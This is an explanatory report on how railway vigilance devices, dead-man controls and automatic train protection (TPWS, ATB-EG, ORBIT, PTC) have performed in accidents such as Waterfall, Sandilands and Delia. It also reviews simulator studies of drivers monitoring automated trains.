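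The Macdona and Jumperkine collisions provide the best evidence that the drivers had not simply misread the signals. The Macdona driver should have dimmed the headlight when passing the front of the other train, whatever the signals showed. The Jumperkine driver should have begun slowing for the speed limit even if both signals had been green. At Beresfield, no comparable action was required between the two signals, so investigators could not rule out that the driver was awake, glanced at the yellow signal and saw the green he expected.

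The drivers at Beckwith and Macdona are the most likely to have been asleep. The ATSB proposed that the driver at Jumperkine was in a near-sleep state, and the driver's prompt reaction to the noise of the points suggests that an unexpected sound was enough to interrupt it. The regular alarms had not done so, and may have become too familiar to make the driver look up. Unlike the alarms, the noise of the points also indicated where the train was.

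The vigilance devices at Beresfield and Jumperkine were working correctly, but neither was due to give another alarm until after the train had passed the red signal. At Beresfield, the train reached the signal 26 seconds after the last button press, on a device with a 60-second silent interval. At Jumperkine, it took 19 seconds, and the silent interval was 40 seconds.

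## Accidents in which the device did not act, or was missing

The crews at Beresfield and Jumperkine had working vigilance devices and kept resetting them. The drivers had no such device in three other fatal accidents, which involved a train at Waterfall in Australia, a tram at Sandilands in south London and a freight locomotive at Delia in Kansas. The train and the tram relied on dead-man controls, which stayed in position after the driver had stopped attending.

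### Waterfall, 2003

On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car electric train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver at the front and a guard at the back. It accelerated at full power and entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h, slightly above the speed at which it would overturn. The train rolled over and hit a rock cutting, killing the driver and six passengers. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, found a "high probability" that an existing medical condition had incapacitated the driver soon after the train left the station. A separate Special Commission of Inquiry determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to Research Data Australia.

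The train was a Tangara, a type that entered service in 1988. Its driver could operate the dead-man control by twisting a handle on the power controller or by resting one or both feet on a pedal. The pedal had to stay in a middle position. Pressing it too hard or too lightly cut the power and applied the emergency brake. In principle, the train would stop if the driver slumped heavily onto the pedal or if the driver's feet slipped off it.

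In practice, a heavy driver could hold the pedal in the middle position without trying. The investigators measured the forces on this train's pedal and five others. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons (about 9 to 10 kilograms of weight). It then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons (about 4 to 5.5 kilograms). The operator, the State Rail Authority, had specified no minimum for this release force.

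The investigators asked three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight to act as incapacitated drivers in a simulator. Someone weighing more than 110 kilograms, with both feet well forward, held the pedal in position with the weight of their legs alone. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kilograms. The volunteers could also hold the pedal with one foot and their legs crossed, or with their knees or feet wedged beneath the desk or a heater. Tests on a moving train confirmed the results. Tests with three volunteers cannot show how often a collapsing driver would end up in one of these positions, but none of the positions was unusual for someone sitting at the controls.

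Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately by wedging the handle of a signalling flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in this train's rear cab and in all 29 other cars they sampled. They had no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever done this.

### What the managers knew, and why the guard did not brake

State Rail had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor told the Tangara project manager that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer, Goninan, replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the fault. In 1991 it accepted that the legs of a driver weighing more than 115 kilograms could theoretically hold the deadman. State Rail received risk assessments and studies of adding a vigilance device, but the only change the investigators found was to the direction the handle twisted,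 which was made for occupational health reasons.

WSWS (2003), a socialist party's news site, reported inquiry testimony from a consultant named Anderson, who had warned about a similar train in 1992 and about the Tangara in 1994 and 1999. He had recommended a vigilance device, but a rail steering committee rejected it, insisting that the train's motion would dislodge an unconscious driver's foot. The tests on a moving train later showed that it might not. WSWS (2004) counted at least three expert reports between 1992 and 1996 that called the pedal inadequate.

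State Rail's medical procedures assumed that the dead-man pedal would stop the train if a driver collapsed. Investigators thought a thorough medical examination should have picked up the driver's obesity and long history of high cholesterol. State Rail was therefore relying on the pedal to make up for weak medical checks, even though its own files showed that the pedal might fail.

The guard was supposed to be another safeguard, and could have called the driver by intercom, signalled by bell or applied the emergency brake. But State Rail had not trained guards to recognise a speeding train or decide what to do about one, and nothing at his end of the train warned of excessive speed. The train had been running fast for about 15 minutes before Waterfall. At least 37% of trains that January exceeded the 75 km/h limit on the straight beyond the station, so high speed there was not unusual.

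The guard also knew the driver as a cautious man. He said he realised something was wrong only when the train did not brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Investigators thought that fatigue and guards' reluctance to challenge drivers might have contributed. The guard's solicitors argued that he had probably had a microsleep, but he denied having slept. According to Railway Gazette, Peter McInerney, who led the Special Commission, concluded that the guard should have noticed the problem and braked. The guard's training helps explain why he didn't.

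### Whether a vigilance device would have stopped the train

A study for the Special Commission concluded that a vigilance device like the one on Sydney's double-deck intercity trains would have prevented the accident. The device's timing depended on the train's speed and the driver's use of the controls. The driver had probably applied full power about 70 seconds before the train overturned. In that time, the device could have braked the train and reduced its speed by at least 10 km/h, enough to keep it upright.

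Other vigilance devices would have been too slow. The push-button device on New South Wales freight locomotives took 94 seconds to apply the brakes, but the train took about 88 seconds to travel from Waterfall to the signal near the curve. Even if the timer had started as the train left the platform, the brakes would have come on at about the time it overturned. The investigators warned that a train could reach a dangerous speed even faster elsewhere, so a vigilance device could not fully replace a reliable dead-man control.

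The conclusion also depends on what had happened to the driver. The autopsy found that one of his coronary arteries was up to 90% blocked, and the lack of blood near his body suggested his circulation might have stopped before the impact. But there was strong evidence that he was tired. He had just returned from a long holiday to shifts starting at 01:12, and had stopped the train 22 and 15 metres beyond the marker at its last two stations. Nobody had switched on the train's data recorders, so investigators reconstructed his use of the controls from signalling records and simulations.

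A driver of his weight could have held the pedal down as easily asleep as with a stopped heart, so the argument against the pedal holds in both cases. The argument for the vigilance device is weaker if he was asleep, because he might have responded to the device while dozing.

### Sandilands, 2016

The dead-man control on the tram at Sandilands, on the Croydon tramway, took much less force to hold than the Tangara's. The driver had to keep pressing down on the power and brake handle with a force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, about the weight of 0.6 to 0.9 kilograms. If the driver let go, an alarm sounded for four seconds and then the tram braked hard.

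At 06:07 on 9 November 2016, in darkness and heavy rain, a tram carrying 69 passengers left a group of tunnels and overturned on a sharp curve. Seven people died and 19 were seriously injured. The driver had worked on the tramway for eight years and driven round that curve at least 693 times since the start of 2015. RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) gives this sequence from the tram's recorder.

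| Time before the 20 km/h sign | Distance from the sign | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 340 m | 79 km/h | The tram passes the driver's usual braking point |
| 8 seconds | 185 m | 79 km/h | The driver moves the handle to brake and back to power, all within about a second |
| 3 seconds | 57 m | 78 km/h | The driver applies the ordinary brake |
| 0 | 0 | 73 km/h | The tram passes the sign and starts to overturn shortly afterwards |

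The dead-man control worked correctly when investigators tested it, and they found no evidence that anyone had disabled it. They concluded that the driver had kept pressing the handle down after losing awareness of the driving task. The device was designed to stop the tram if a driver fell unconscious from the seat, and RAIB points out that the weight of an arm may be enough to hold the handle down. Requiring more force might have made this less likely but would also have increased drivers' risk of strain injuries.

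The tram would have stayed upright at any speed up to 49 km/h. On rails with good grip, it needed about 144 metres of full ordinary braking to slow to that speed, though the wet rails could have lengthened the distance. If the driver had kept braking after he briefly moved the handle at 185 metres, he might well have prevented the accident. Instead he returned to power. He later said that he had become disoriented and thought he was travelling in the opposite direction, away from the curve. A person can therefore operate the main control, and press it down throughout, while badly mistaken about where the vehicle is.

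A vigilance device might not have acted in time either. The driver had little to do for about 49 seconds before his usual braking point, which was 16 seconds before the sign. If he last used the controls at the start of that period, a device with a 60-second silent interval would have sounded about five seconds before the sign. If moving the handle also reset the timer, as it does on many modern devices, the movement eight seconds before the sign would have prevented that alarm. A device with a shorter interval could have sounded inside the tunnels and might have brought the driver's attention back in time.

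### How likely a microsleep was

RAIB judged that the driver had probably lost awareness because he had so little to do, and that he had possibly had a microsleep. It uses "probable" when only a small uncertainty remains and "possible" when there is significantly more doubt.

The evidence for tiredness was indirect. The driver usually slept for five and a half to six hours before early shifts, and someone had used his phone to download a work document at about 11 p.m. the night before, although he said he had gone to bed by 10. He fell asleep easily, occasionally napped in the afternoon and slept longer on days off, which RAIB regarded as possible signs of insufficient sleep. RAIB also relied on having found no other explanation for why he lost awareness on a route he had driven routinely for years. But he said he felt normally rested, and his shifts that week carried no exceptional risk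 of fatigue.

A driver could make a similar mistake while awake. Nine days earlier, a different driver had confused two gaps between the tunnels, braked late and entered the same curve at more than 45 km/h, close to the speed at which a tram would overturn. The gaps were hard to tell apart, especially in the dark, so the driver in the later accident could have braked late for a similar reason. However, he briefly reapplied power, which suggests he was more seriously confused.

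Even when a driver certainly dozes, the lapse may be too short for a timer to help. Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents* describes a passenger train that hit the buffers at King's Cross station, London, at about 4 mph (6 km/h). The driver reported briefly closing her eyes because they felt tired and were stinging. The emergency braking came nine seconds after she had briefly used the brake, too late to prevent the collision. After Sandilands, the Croydon operator installed cameras that track drivers' eyelids and heads and can in principle detect much shorter lapses than a timer can.

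### Delia, 1997

At about 2:15 a.m. on 2 July 1997, a Union Pacific freight train ran past a stop signal at the end of a siding near Delia, Kansas, and hit the side of another freight train on the main line. The driver of the first train died. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), a letter to the Federal Railroad Administration, concluded that he had probably fallen asleep after entering the siding.

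Evidence from the crew of the other train supported this conclusion. When he did not dim his headlight, they flashed their own and called him repeatedly by radio, but he never answered. He eventually dimmed his headlight, possibly because the other train's horn had woken him, but he did not brake. The NTSB thought he might have been too drowsy, startled or disoriented to realise that he needed to.

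The train took 9 minutes 24 seconds to travel from the signal at the entrance to the siding to the one at its end. The NTSB reasoned that an alerter might have detected the driver's inactivity and woken him sooner, depending on its timing and when he began to fall asleep. He might then have stopped the train, or at least escaped alive. The NTSB's formal finding was only that an alerter "may have helped the engineer stay awake".

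The long interval makes this plausible. Under the later federal rule, an alerter must sound after at most 130 seconds of inactivity at low speed. If the driver had fallen asleep as soon as he entered the siding and touched nothing, the first alarm would have sounded with more than seven minutes left. If he had slept through it, the alerter would have stopped the train. But if he fell asleep in the last two minutes, he might not have heard an alarm.

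The driver at Delia might also have answered each alarm without fully waking. He could apparently dim a headlight without recognising that he had to brake, and he might have pressed a reset button in the same state. An alerter with a 130-second interval would have sounded at least four times in the siding if he used no other control, but the driver at Beckwith reset his vigilance device at least eight times in similar circumstances.

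### The request for an alerter that dozing drivers cannot reset

The NTSB had been worried about this for years. After two Norfolk Southern freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, it asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to investigate the best design for an alerter. The FRA began research on modifying existing alerters so that drivers could not reset them while dozing, and approved money for a prototype. The contractor then withdrew, saying the modification would have no market because railroads were going to adopt equipment that kept trains apart automatically.

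In August 1997, a month after the Delia collision, the agency told the NTSB that it would spend no more on the idea. It argued that its work on fatigue and automatic train separation dealt with the underlying problems. The NTSB replied that automatic train separation would not be widespread enough for the foreseeable future, and recorded the agency's response as unacceptable. The collision at Macdona seven years later supports the NTSB's position. The line still had no automatic protection, and the driver's habitual use of the throttle and horn had kept resetting the alerter.

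In 1999 the NTSB asked for a rule requiring a "cognitive alerter", one that a driver could not reset by reflex, on every locomotive operating on a line without automatic train separation. The 2013 text of the federal freight rule still allowed drivers to reset an alerter with a simple manual action or by using their other controls. The NTSB's argument for a cognitive alerter was reasonable, but the Delia accident provides no evidence for or against it, because the locomotive had no alerter of any kind.

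### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study accidents, so they see the occasions when a safeguard failed or was missing. If a vigilance device stops a train after its driver collapses, there may be no damage and no public investigation. The proportion of emergencies in which a device works is

reliability = trains stopped ÷ (trains stopped + trains not stopped)

and accident reports supply only some of the trains not stopped. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 drivers collapse on trains with one device and 100 on trains with another. The first device stops 95 trains and the second stops 50, and every other train crashes. Investigators will write 5 reports about the first device and 50 about the second. Every report will describe a failure, even though the first device nearly always works. Without knowing how many drivers collapsed, a reader cannot calculate either device's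 reliability from the reports.

RAIB's investigation of the Sandilands accident shows that much can go unreported even when no device is involved. Investigators analysed 88,292 passages of trams through the approach to the curve over almost two years. Only two, the accident and the incident nine days earlier, involved speeds close to those that would overturn a tram. Yet 21 of the 59 drivers who answered a questionnaire said they had missed their usual braking point in the tunnels at some time, and nine of those had used the emergency brake to slow down for the curve. None had told their managers, often because they feared the consequences.

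The speed records might not show these recoveries, because a driver who braked late but hard enough could still reach the curve at a normal speed. Of the tramway's 146 drivers, 87 did not return the questionnaire, and drivers who had made a mistake may have been more or less willing to reply than the rest. But even if none of those 87 had ever missed the braking point, about one in seven of all the drivers would have.

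Accident reports are also much better evidence about equipment than about states of mind. Engineers can measure the force on a pedal again and have volunteers sit on the same seat, but they cannot re-examine the driver's state of mind in the last minute before the accident. The drivers at Waterfall and Delia died, and RAIB cautioned that the Sandilands driver's account of his confusion might have been his best attempt to explain the accident rather than a true memory.

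Hindsight makes signs of fatigue look more informative than they are. In the same questionnaire, 38 of the 59 Croydon drivers said they had felt fatigued while driving a tram. An investigator who looked into any of those drivers after an accident would probably find short nights or early starts, whatever had caused the accident. To show that such signs predict accidents, researchers would need to compare the sleep of drivers who had accidents with that of drivers who worked similar shifts without incident. None of the three investigations based its conclusion about the driver on such a comparison.

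### Counts of successful interventions

There appears to be no published count of the trains that dead-man controls or vigilance devices have stopped after a driver fell asleep or collapsed. London Trams recorded eight reports of faults in the dead-man controls of this type of tram between 2011 and 2016, and found nothing wrong in five of those cases. These reports do not show how many drivers needed the controls.

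German drivers' accounts of the Sifa suggest that even a complete list of automatic brakings would include many drivers who were merely busy. It would also miss every driver whom an alarm woke in time, because the recorder would show an ordinary button press.

RAIB also describes two incidents near Reading, west of London, in March and November 2015, in which fatigued drivers passed red signals after long night shifts. Both times, Britain's Train Protection and Warning System braked the train, and nobody was hurt. Unlike a vigilance device, that system responds to a train passing a red signal, so it could stop these trains without detecting that their drivers were tired.

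## Signals passed at danger after automatic braking was added

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stopped both trains near Reading in 2015 before they could hit anything, but both incidents still count as SPADs. A railway can therefore become much safer while its drivers keep passing red signals. Researchers need to measure the number of SPADs separately from their risk to tell whether drivers became more attentive or their lapses became less dangerous.

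### How TPWS stops a train

Britain's older Automatic Warning System (AWS) let a driver cancel a warning and carry on. After a crash at Watford Junction in 1996, the railway author Stanley Hall, whom McLeod and colleagues quote, found it almost inconceivable that a driver could acknowledge two warnings and still not brake, "yet it happens". TPWS does not depend on the driver's answer. Britain installed it in the years after the Ladbroke Grove collision and finished by the end of 2003. At a signal that has it, the system works as follows:

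1. When the signal is red, two pairs of transmitters on the track switch on. One pair lies some distance before the signal and the other lies at the signal.
2. As the train passes the first transmitter before the signal, a timer on the train starts.
3. If the train reaches the second transmitter before the timer runs out, it is going too fast, and the emergency brake comes on.
4. At the signal, the two transmitters lie together. A train detects both at once and brakes, whatever its speed.
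5. The brake stays on for about a minute, and the driver cannot release it sooner.

The spacing of the transmitters sets the speed limit:

speed limit = distance between transmitters ÷ timer setting

With transmitters 20 metres apart and a one-second timer, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Freight trains brake less well, so their timers run slightly longer, which gives them a lower limit over the same transmitters.

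This checks the train's speed at only one point, so a driver can pass it just below the limit, stop braking and run through the red signal. Only the transmitters at the signal will then trigger the brakes, which should stop the train in the clear track beyond. The standard layout suits trains approaching at up to about 75 mph (120 km/h), and a faster train may run past the clear track.

### Where TPWS does not help

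According to Railway Gazette, TPWS covers only about 40% of Britain's main-line network, mostly at high-risk places such as signals protecting junctions. Elsewhere a driver can still pass a red signal without the train braking.

On 19 June 2026, a passenger train hit the back of a stationary one near Elstow, south of Bedford. The crash killed the driver of the moving train and injured more than 160 people. Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* (2026) gives the investigators' early findings. The train passed a red signal at about 58 mph (93 km/h) while accelerating. The driver first braked about ten seconds before the collision, at 76 mph (122 km/h), and the train hit at about 50 mph (80 km/h). As of October, investigators had not yet explained why the train passed the signal.

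Black Country Radio's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 'passed red signal'* quotes the leader of the drivers' union ASLEF, who asked why the site had no TPWS and said it would have prevented the accident. The recorded speeds support him. The train slowed from 76 to 50 mph in its last ten seconds, and at that rate it could have stopped from 58 mph in about 290 metres. It travelled about 280 metres in those ten seconds, and had already covered at least 480 metres while speeding up from 58 to 76 mph, even if it accelerated briskly. An emergency brake at the signal should therefore have stopped it with several hundred metres to spare.

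That calculation assumes good grip between wheel and rail. At Salisbury in 2021, a driver responded to a yellow caution signal by braking before reaching it, and demanded emergency braking about 12 seconds later. RAIB found that TPWS made a second emergency demand as the train approached the red signal, but the wheels were already sliding, almost certainly because the rails were slippery. The second demand could not add any braking because the emergency brake was already on. The train reached the junction and collided with another.

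More advanced equipment has the same limit. Two passenger trains collided near Talerddig in Wales on 21 October 2024, killing a passenger. RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report* notes that the line used the European Train Control System, which supervises speed continuously, and that grip was poor. RAIB's *Report 08/2026* (2026) describes how one train had slid past its stopping point with its sanding equipment not working.

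### Counts and risk in Great Britain

The relation between SPADs and collisions is

collisions per year = SPADs per year × chance that a SPAD leads to a collision

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) mainly reduces the chance that a signal passed at danger (SPAD) leads to a collision. Its speed check can prevent a SPAD by stopping a train short of a red signal, but the transmitters at the signal act only after the train has passed it. In an invented example, a railway has 600 SPADs a year and one in 600 leads to a collision, so it should expect one collision a year. If the number of SPADs then halves and automatic braking cuts the chance of a collision to one in 3,000, the railway should expect one collision in ten years, a 90% fall in risk from a 50% fall in SPADs combined with the lower chance of collision.

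Britain had roughly 600 SPADs a year in the late 1990s, before TPWS, and about half that many in 2024–25. *Rail safety* (2025), published by the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), describes a gradual fall from April 1999 to March 2013, then an increase, then a low of 203 in the pandemic year 2020–21. The number rose again to 305 in the year to March 2025. RSSB, the industry's own safety body, counted 306, according to the rail union RMT's summary, *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25*.

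Estimates of risk are less precise. Railway Gazette estimates that TPWS reduced the combined risk from SPADs, speeding and buffer-stop collisions by 60%. If the chance of a collision per SPAD fell by 60% while the number of SPADs halved, the risk from SPADs would now be about a fifth of its earlier level. This calculation is rough because the 60% includes other hazards and some SPADs that TPWS prevented altogether. ORR gives no percentage but says that TPWS greatly reduced both serious SPADs and the overall risk from SPADs.

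The number of SPADs rose by half between 2020–21 and 2024–25. ORR's annual health and safety report for 2024–25 found that the number of high-risk events had remained relatively stable while SPADs continued to increase. This is what one would expect if automatic braking makes most SPADs harmless, but there are too few collisions to confirm it. ORR counted eight between trains on the main line in 2024–25, including the one at Talerddig, where the main problem was poor grip.

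These figures do not show that railways have solved the problem of attention. RMT's summary reports that 47% of respondents to a rail fatigue survey had to make an effort to stay awake at least once a week. Respondents may not be typical of drivers, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a workforce that has become reliably alert. Speeding is also still a problem where no equipment prevents it. In 2026, Richard Hines, the chief inspector of railways, called it one of the most significant and insufficiently controlled risks on the railway (Hines, in *Chief Inspector’s review*).

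### Other reasons the numbers changed

The fall in SPADs began in 1999, before most signals had TPWS, and continued for about nine years after the railway had finished installing it. The count then rose while the equipment was still in place, so TPWS alone cannot explain the pattern. In the same period, British railways moved or altered signals that trains had passed repeatedly, and taught drivers to brake earlier and more cautiously. Either change could reduce SPADs, and the training might do so by improving drivers' attention. The halving of the count therefore does not measure the separate effect of TPWS, the signal changes or the training.

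The number of SPADs also depends on traffic. The low of 203 came when the railway was running fewer trains. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, SPADs rose by 18, or about 6%, while passenger journeys rose by 7%, so the rate per journey hardly changed. Journeys are a crude measure, though, because a fuller train adds passengers without meeting any more red signals. The increase of 18 could also be chance, since two successive years with the same underlying risk will typically differ by about 24 if SPADs happen independently. The increase of 102 since the pandemic is far too large for chance to explain.

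A better measure would be SPADs per red signal approached. A late train meets more red signals than one running on time, so a less punctual railway may have more SPADs even if its drivers behave the same way.

Reporting also affects any claim about causes. ORR wanted better and more consistent recording of why SPADs happened. RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* (2026) reports that completion of this information improved substantially, reaching 95% for SPADs between April 2021 and October 2025. An apparent increase over those years in SPADs caused by distraction might therefore mean only that more managers had filled in the form. There is no equally complete record from the years before TPWS to use in testing whether drivers' lapses became less common.

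### The Dutch gap below 40 km/h

ATB-EG, the most common train protection system in the Netherlands, supervises only part of the driver's task. After a yellow signal, the driver must slow to 40 km/h and prepare to stop at the next signal. ATB-EG brakes the train unless its speed has fallen to 40 km/h or the driver has started braking, but it does not check whether the braking is strong enough to stop at a red signal. A train can therefore pass a red signal at 40 km/h, or faster if the driver is braking lightly.

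*To Beep or Not to Beep* (van der Weide, Schreibers and Weeda, 2022) attributes about 200 SPADs a year to the gap. A train at 40 km/h has about a twelfth of the kinetic energy it has at 140 km/h, so ATB-EG removed much of the danger even where it did not prevent the SPAD. But a low-speed collision in Amsterdam in 2012 still killed one person and injured 180.

The railway's interim measure was ORBIT, a warning system that compares the train's satellite position, speed and braking ability with the location of the next red signal. It warns the driver when the train is approaching too fast but never applies the brakes. It covers about 6,000 of 11,700 signals, mainly those at the most hazardous places, such as points. Van der Weide and colleagues report an analysis that found ORBIT could in theory have helped in 84% of the SPADs from 2004 to 2008. That figure does not account for whether drivers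 would have responded in time.

Seventeen drivers tested the alarm in a simulator. They also had to solve a sum every 15 seconds, because distraction often plays a part in SPADs. An "attention" warning came a few seconds before the main alarm. The first three drivers were told to check the signal when they heard this warning and brake only if necessary, but all three braked at once and called this their natural reaction. In a second round with 14 drivers, the last signal turned red unexpectedly during the approach, so every driver received at least one warning. The median time to start braking was 1.2 seconds across all warnings. Because the brakes also took time to act, trains began to slow after about three seconds, by which time a train at 40 km/h has travelled 33 metres.

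A prompt response to ORBIT is more useful than a prompt response to a vigilance device, because the driver responds by braking. ORBIT has no cancel button, so a driver cannot learn to silence it without slowing the train. It also sounds rarely. The average Dutch driver has a SPAD only once in 10 to 15 years, and the designers made the warning sound more often than that to give drivers time to act.

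False warnings could still undermine it. The signal may have changed to green before the warning reaches the train, or the driver may already be braking as intended. A driver who received one unnecessary warning a month would get 120 to 180 of them for every SPAD they would otherwise have had. The simulator did not reproduce communication delays, so it could not show how drivers would react after months of outdated warnings.

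Van der Weide and colleagues then tried ORBIT for 20 days in regular service between The Hague and Venlo. They concluded that it identified hazardous situations effectively but needed small adjustments to avoid too many unnecessary warnings. The trial was far too small to show a reduction in SPADs. At 200 a year, the whole country would have had only about 11 in 20 days, and the trial covered only one route. The tests support ORBIT as a warning that drivers understand and act on, but they did not measure its effect on the number of SPADs.

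### Positive Train Control

In 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and collided with a freight train, killing 25 people. The US Congress then required Positive Train Control (PTC), which is designed to stop a train before it passes a red signal, on main lines carrying passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. The first deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it, and the railroads finished installing PTC on the required lines in December 2020.

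A PTC computer on the locomotive tracks where the train is, how fast it may go and where it must stop. It repeatedly calculates the braking distance, warns the driver when the margin is running out, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake enough. If the driver falls asleep before a red signal, the train should still stop short of it. Unlike the part of TPWS at the signal, PTC should reduce the number of SPADs as well as their risk.

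Where the rules allow a train to move at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), ready to stop for anything ahead, the mandate does not require PTC to prevent it from hitting another train. The driver must still watch the line to avoid a collision.

The case for PTC rests mainly on how it works, because before-and-after evidence is hard to interpret. Railroads switched PTC on in stages over several years, and the collisions it prevents were already rare. Suppose a network averaged one such collision a year. Even if PTC did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of no collisions in the first year and a 5% chance of none in the first three. The American finding that one-person and two-person freight crews were almost equally safe under PTC comes from comparing crews, not the years before and after PTC.

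### Errors after an automatic stop

Automatic braking also creates a new task for the driver, who has to work out why the train has stopped. In one of McLeod and colleagues' scenarios, a driver passes a red signal without realising it, and TPWS applies the brakes. The driver overlooks the TPWS light and assumes that AWS has braked the train for no good reason, so he or she resets the equipment and drives on towards whatever the signal was protecting.

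This reset-and-continue error is dangerous because the train is already past the transmitters, and the equipment will not stop it again unless it reaches another protected signal. A driver could reasonably blame AWS for the stop. Black Country Radio reports that the stationary train at Elstow had stopped because a fault in its AWS equipment applied the brakes. British rules require a driver whom TPWS has stopped to speak to the signaller before moving, but a driver who blames AWS may not realise that the rule applies. McLeod and colleagues built the scenario to analyse risk, and it does not show how often drivers make the error.

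In March 2015, the crew of a steam-hauled charter train near Wootton Bassett overrode an automatic stop. AWS had begun to brake the train after the driver failed to acknowledge a warning for a speed restriction. The crew cancelled the braking before the train stopped, in a way that also disabled later AWS and TPWS brake demands. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across a junction on a high-speed line. Another train had gone through the junction 44 seconds earlier. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, banned the operator from its network.

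Drivers may also come to depend on the equipment. Van der Weide and colleagues mention anecdotes of Dutch drivers relying on ATB, and worry that some would wait for ORBIT's warning before braking, which would be hazardous at the 5,700 signals ORBIT does not cover. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues list complacency among the common causes of accidents involving automated systems in Britain, China and Iran. They recommend that automatic braking should respond to the unsafe situation rather than to a driver's failure to acknowledge a warning. TPWS would have braked the train in this way at the red signal at Wootton Bassett if the crew had left the equipment working.

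## Simulator studies of drivers supervising automated trains

Under automatic protection, the driver still works the throttle and brakes, but in supervised automatic operation (grade 2) the system works them and the driver watches. Researchers began simulating this job in the 1990s, when American engineers were planning high-speed trains that would share tracks with slower ones and pass through level crossings. Of the railway evidence, these experiments come closest to the work of monitoring an automated vehicle, because participants watched a simulated train that usually drove itself well and had to notice when something went wrong.

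### Three-hour shifts with an autopilot

The Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, ran this research with engineers from MIT. *Human Factors Phase III* (Lanzilotta and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment from the 1990s in which 12 MIT students operated a simulated high-speed train. After six hours of training, each student worked three shifts of three hours, shuttling between two stations 50 km apart. In one shift, the student drove by hand. In another, a cruise control held the speed the student set, and a second system stopped the train at the right place in stations. In the third, an autopilot controlled the speed throughout.

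Each student faced 18 emergencies in the nine hours. Six were brake failures, shown by slowly falling pressure on a gauge, and six were motor failures, shown by a zero reading on another gauge. Both indications stayed on the instrument panel until the student dealt with the failure. In the other six emergencies, a car got stuck on a level crossing ahead. The table gives the average time to respond correctly, with the longest time in brackets.

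| Emergency | Manual | Cruise control and programmed stop | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | 22.8 s (61.9) | 32.7 s (119.2) | 22.0 s (78.1) |
| Motor failure | 11.4 s (78.7) | 20.1 s (122.6) | 12.7 s (38.6) |
| Car on the crossing | 4.1 s (14.8) | 4.1 s (14.8) | 5.1 s (17.4) |

The students noticed instrument failures about as quickly with the autopilot as when driving by hand. They did worst with partial automation, where their times also varied most. Lanzilotta and Sheridan suggest that students using cruise control spent more time looking outside for places where they had to change speed, and so neglected the panel. The autopilot removed that task and left them free to look for faults.

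The difference in variation was statistically significant, but it depends heavily on a few slow responses. The longest motor response under partial automation, 122.6 seconds, accounts for about half of the variation among that group's 24 responses. The significance test also assumes that response times follow a bell curve, and these clearly do not.

For the stuck car, Lanzilotta and Sheridan concluded that automation had no effect on response time. The experiment was too small to support such a firm conclusion. If the responses are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the autopilot's effect runs from about 1.4 seconds faster to 3.4 seconds slower, and a train at 100 km/h travels 94 metres in 3.4 seconds. In addition, the cars could get stuck only at a few fixed crossings, so the students knew where to look.

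The students felt that automation made them less aware. Nine of the 12 ranked manual driving highest for awareness, and nine ranked the autopilot lowest. Six still ranked the autopilot as their favourite mode. They found the work fairly boring even when driving by hand, and one joked about naming the objects beside the track.

### Equipment failures and stalled cars

Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005), in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, set out to repeat the comparison with rarer failures but made them about twice as frequent. They describe the earlier experiment as having six failures in each 45-minute trip, and they gave their own participants about two. Lanzilotta and Sheridan's shifts actually had four, six or eight emergencies in three hours. Leaving out the stuck cars, their students met an equipment failure about every 45 minutes on average,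 while the 2005 participants met one about every 22 minutes.

Twelve people, most of them MIT students, made one 45-minute round trip in each of three modes: manual, cruise control and autopilot. The cruise control held a set speed but did not brake. The panel showed a motor failure for 12 seconds and an overheating bearing for 20, so anyone who looked later missed the fault. At intervals the experimenter paused the simulation, blanked the screens and asked about the train's speed, position and condition. The table combines these results with counts from *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability* (Marinakos, 1997), a thesis on the same experiment.

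| | Manual | Cruise control | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures noticed | 21 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 22 of 27 |
| False alarms | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of speed | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Knowledge of bearing temperature | Worst | Middle | Best |
| Participants who found it most stressful | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Participants who preferred it | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Marinakos and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity, the ability to tell a failure from normal readings, between driving with the autopilot and driving by hand. Participants noticed 81% of failures with the autopilot and 75% without it. There were so few failures that the autopilot's true effect on the detection rate could be anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 28. Participants clearly still watched the panel when using the autopilot, but the experiment could have missed a moderate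 decline in detection.

Participants detected 81% of failures in the first 15 minutes of the trip and 68% in the last 15, a typical vigilance decrement. False alarms also fell, from five in the first 15 minutes to none in the last 15, so participants had apparently become less willing to report failures rather than less able to recognise them.

The way the experiment paid participants may partly explain why they were more aware with the autopilot. They earned a dollar for each correct answer about the train's condition, the same as for avoiding a collision, so a participant with nothing to control could earn money by memorising the dials. One explained that the autopilot left time for "systematically checking all the information". Few drivers would check details such as bearing temperature that diligently halfway through an ordinary night shift.

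The participants did worse under automation when a car blocked the line. They could see cars from about 500 metres, and the speed limit at crossings was 100 km/h. Everyone included in the comparison of stopping distances braked fully with the ordinary brake, then decided whether to add the emergency brake. On average, they stopped farthest from the car when driving by hand. One participant stopped 95 metres short by hand but only 4 metres short under the autopilot, while another stopped 80 metres short by hand and 66 metres short under the autopilot.

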